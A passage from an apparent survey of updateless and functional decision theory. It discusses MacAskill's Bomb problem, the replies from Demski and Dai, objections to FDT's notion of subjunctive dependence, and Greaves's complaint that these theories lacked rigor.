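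If the simulation does see a bomb, your policy for that situation determines the prediction. Let L be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. A policy of taking Left has an expected cost of L divided by a trillion trillion, while taking Right costs almost exactly $100. UDT therefore recommends Left unless L is more than $100 trillion trillion. If the predictor were only 99% accurate, UDT would recommend Right for any L above about $10,000.

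Demski compares objecting to Left with complaining about a bet after losing it. The agent accepted odds of a trillion trillion to one, and losing doesn't make the bet a mistake. He also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do in the whole arrangement. On average, a trillion trillion people with the Left policy would have to play before one of them burned, and the rest would each save $100.

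The comparison with gambling is incomplete, because a gambler who has seen the dice can't take back his stake, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. She also needs a reason to carry out the policy, and Demski's answer gives her only a reason to have wanted it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem, assuming that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. MacAskill could grant that assumption in Bomb and still deny that it gives her a reason to take the box with the bomb.

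Dai concedes more than Demski does. Someone who sees the bomb might reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. She cares about whichever person she is. UDT can't represent this kind of self-concern, which is one of the problems on Dai's list. Another commenter points out that even she would have bound herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agrees, but says she could reply that she never bound herself, and he isn't sure how to answer her. He thinks this may be a problem for applying UDT to people, but not for building AI, since there seems to be no reason to give a machine such values.

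Bomb differs from counterfactual mugging mainly in that the loss is far worse and far less likely. A UDT agent who pays Omega also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since it knows that paying will lose it $100 and gain it nothing. People who were willing to pay the $100 may still be unwilling to burn to death for the same reason.

### Objections to the dependence

Other criticisms concern how FDT links an agent's choice to a prediction, and they apply to some versions of UDT more than others. Schwarz objects that an FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give, and anything follows from a false mathematical statement. This is another form of the spurious counterfactual problem, which proof-based versions of UDT avoid only in the settings their theorems cover. Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an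 ordinary possibility. Updateless EDT similarly conditions on the agent's decision rule, so it largely avoids this objection.

MacAskill raises three further difficulties:

- **Predictors who don't run your algorithm.** A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT would then seem to recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski replies that two-boxing may be right here. A version of UDT that uses conditional probabilities can count the correlation, but it then has to deal with the smoking lesion.
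- **Sudden jumps.** Imagine making something like the smoking lesion gradually more complicated until it counts as a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing. Demski answers that any theory's advice can flip when two options are close in value. But here one-boxing could go from being $1,000 worse to being $979,000 better, so his answer works only if dependence comes in degrees.
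- **No fact about which algorithm is running.** A foreign calculator displays a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether it runs the same algorithm depends on what the sign means there. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether a predictor runs your algorithm either. Demski accepts that this is a big challenge, but thinks we need such facts anyway to say which organisms suffer. In Dai's UDT the world is already a program, so the difficulty moves to choosing a program that describes the physical world.

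### Greaves's complaint

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Greaves also said that nobody had written up timeless, updateless or functional decision theory as precisely and rigorously as philosophers had written about CDT and EDT. She wasn't sure whether they offered a real competitor or only intriguing ideas that might lead to one. If she was right, the second premise is also doubtful, because nobody can work out the payoffs of following a theory without knowing which choices it requires.

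Part of the complaint no longer holds. For a single agent that knows the probabilities of each policy's outcomes, UDT is as exact as CDT, and the mechanised graphs of 2023 cover chance and observation. Slepnev's agent was already exact before Greaves spoke, though it observes nothing. Demski says that FDT was partly vague by design, because its authors meant it as an umbrella term, and that UDT shows the main points more concretely.

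*Cheating Death in Damascus* brought FDT into a leading philosophy journal in 2020, but it still relies on "subjunctive dependence", the link between an agent and anything else that computes the same function. Neither the paper nor the later proofs provide a general way to work out what depends on what. Demski argues that CDT has a similar gap, since it takes the causal structure of a problem as given. But CDT's gap is smaller because, as Barnett notes, Pearl's work provides a clear method for inferring causal models, and there is no comparable method for logical dependence.
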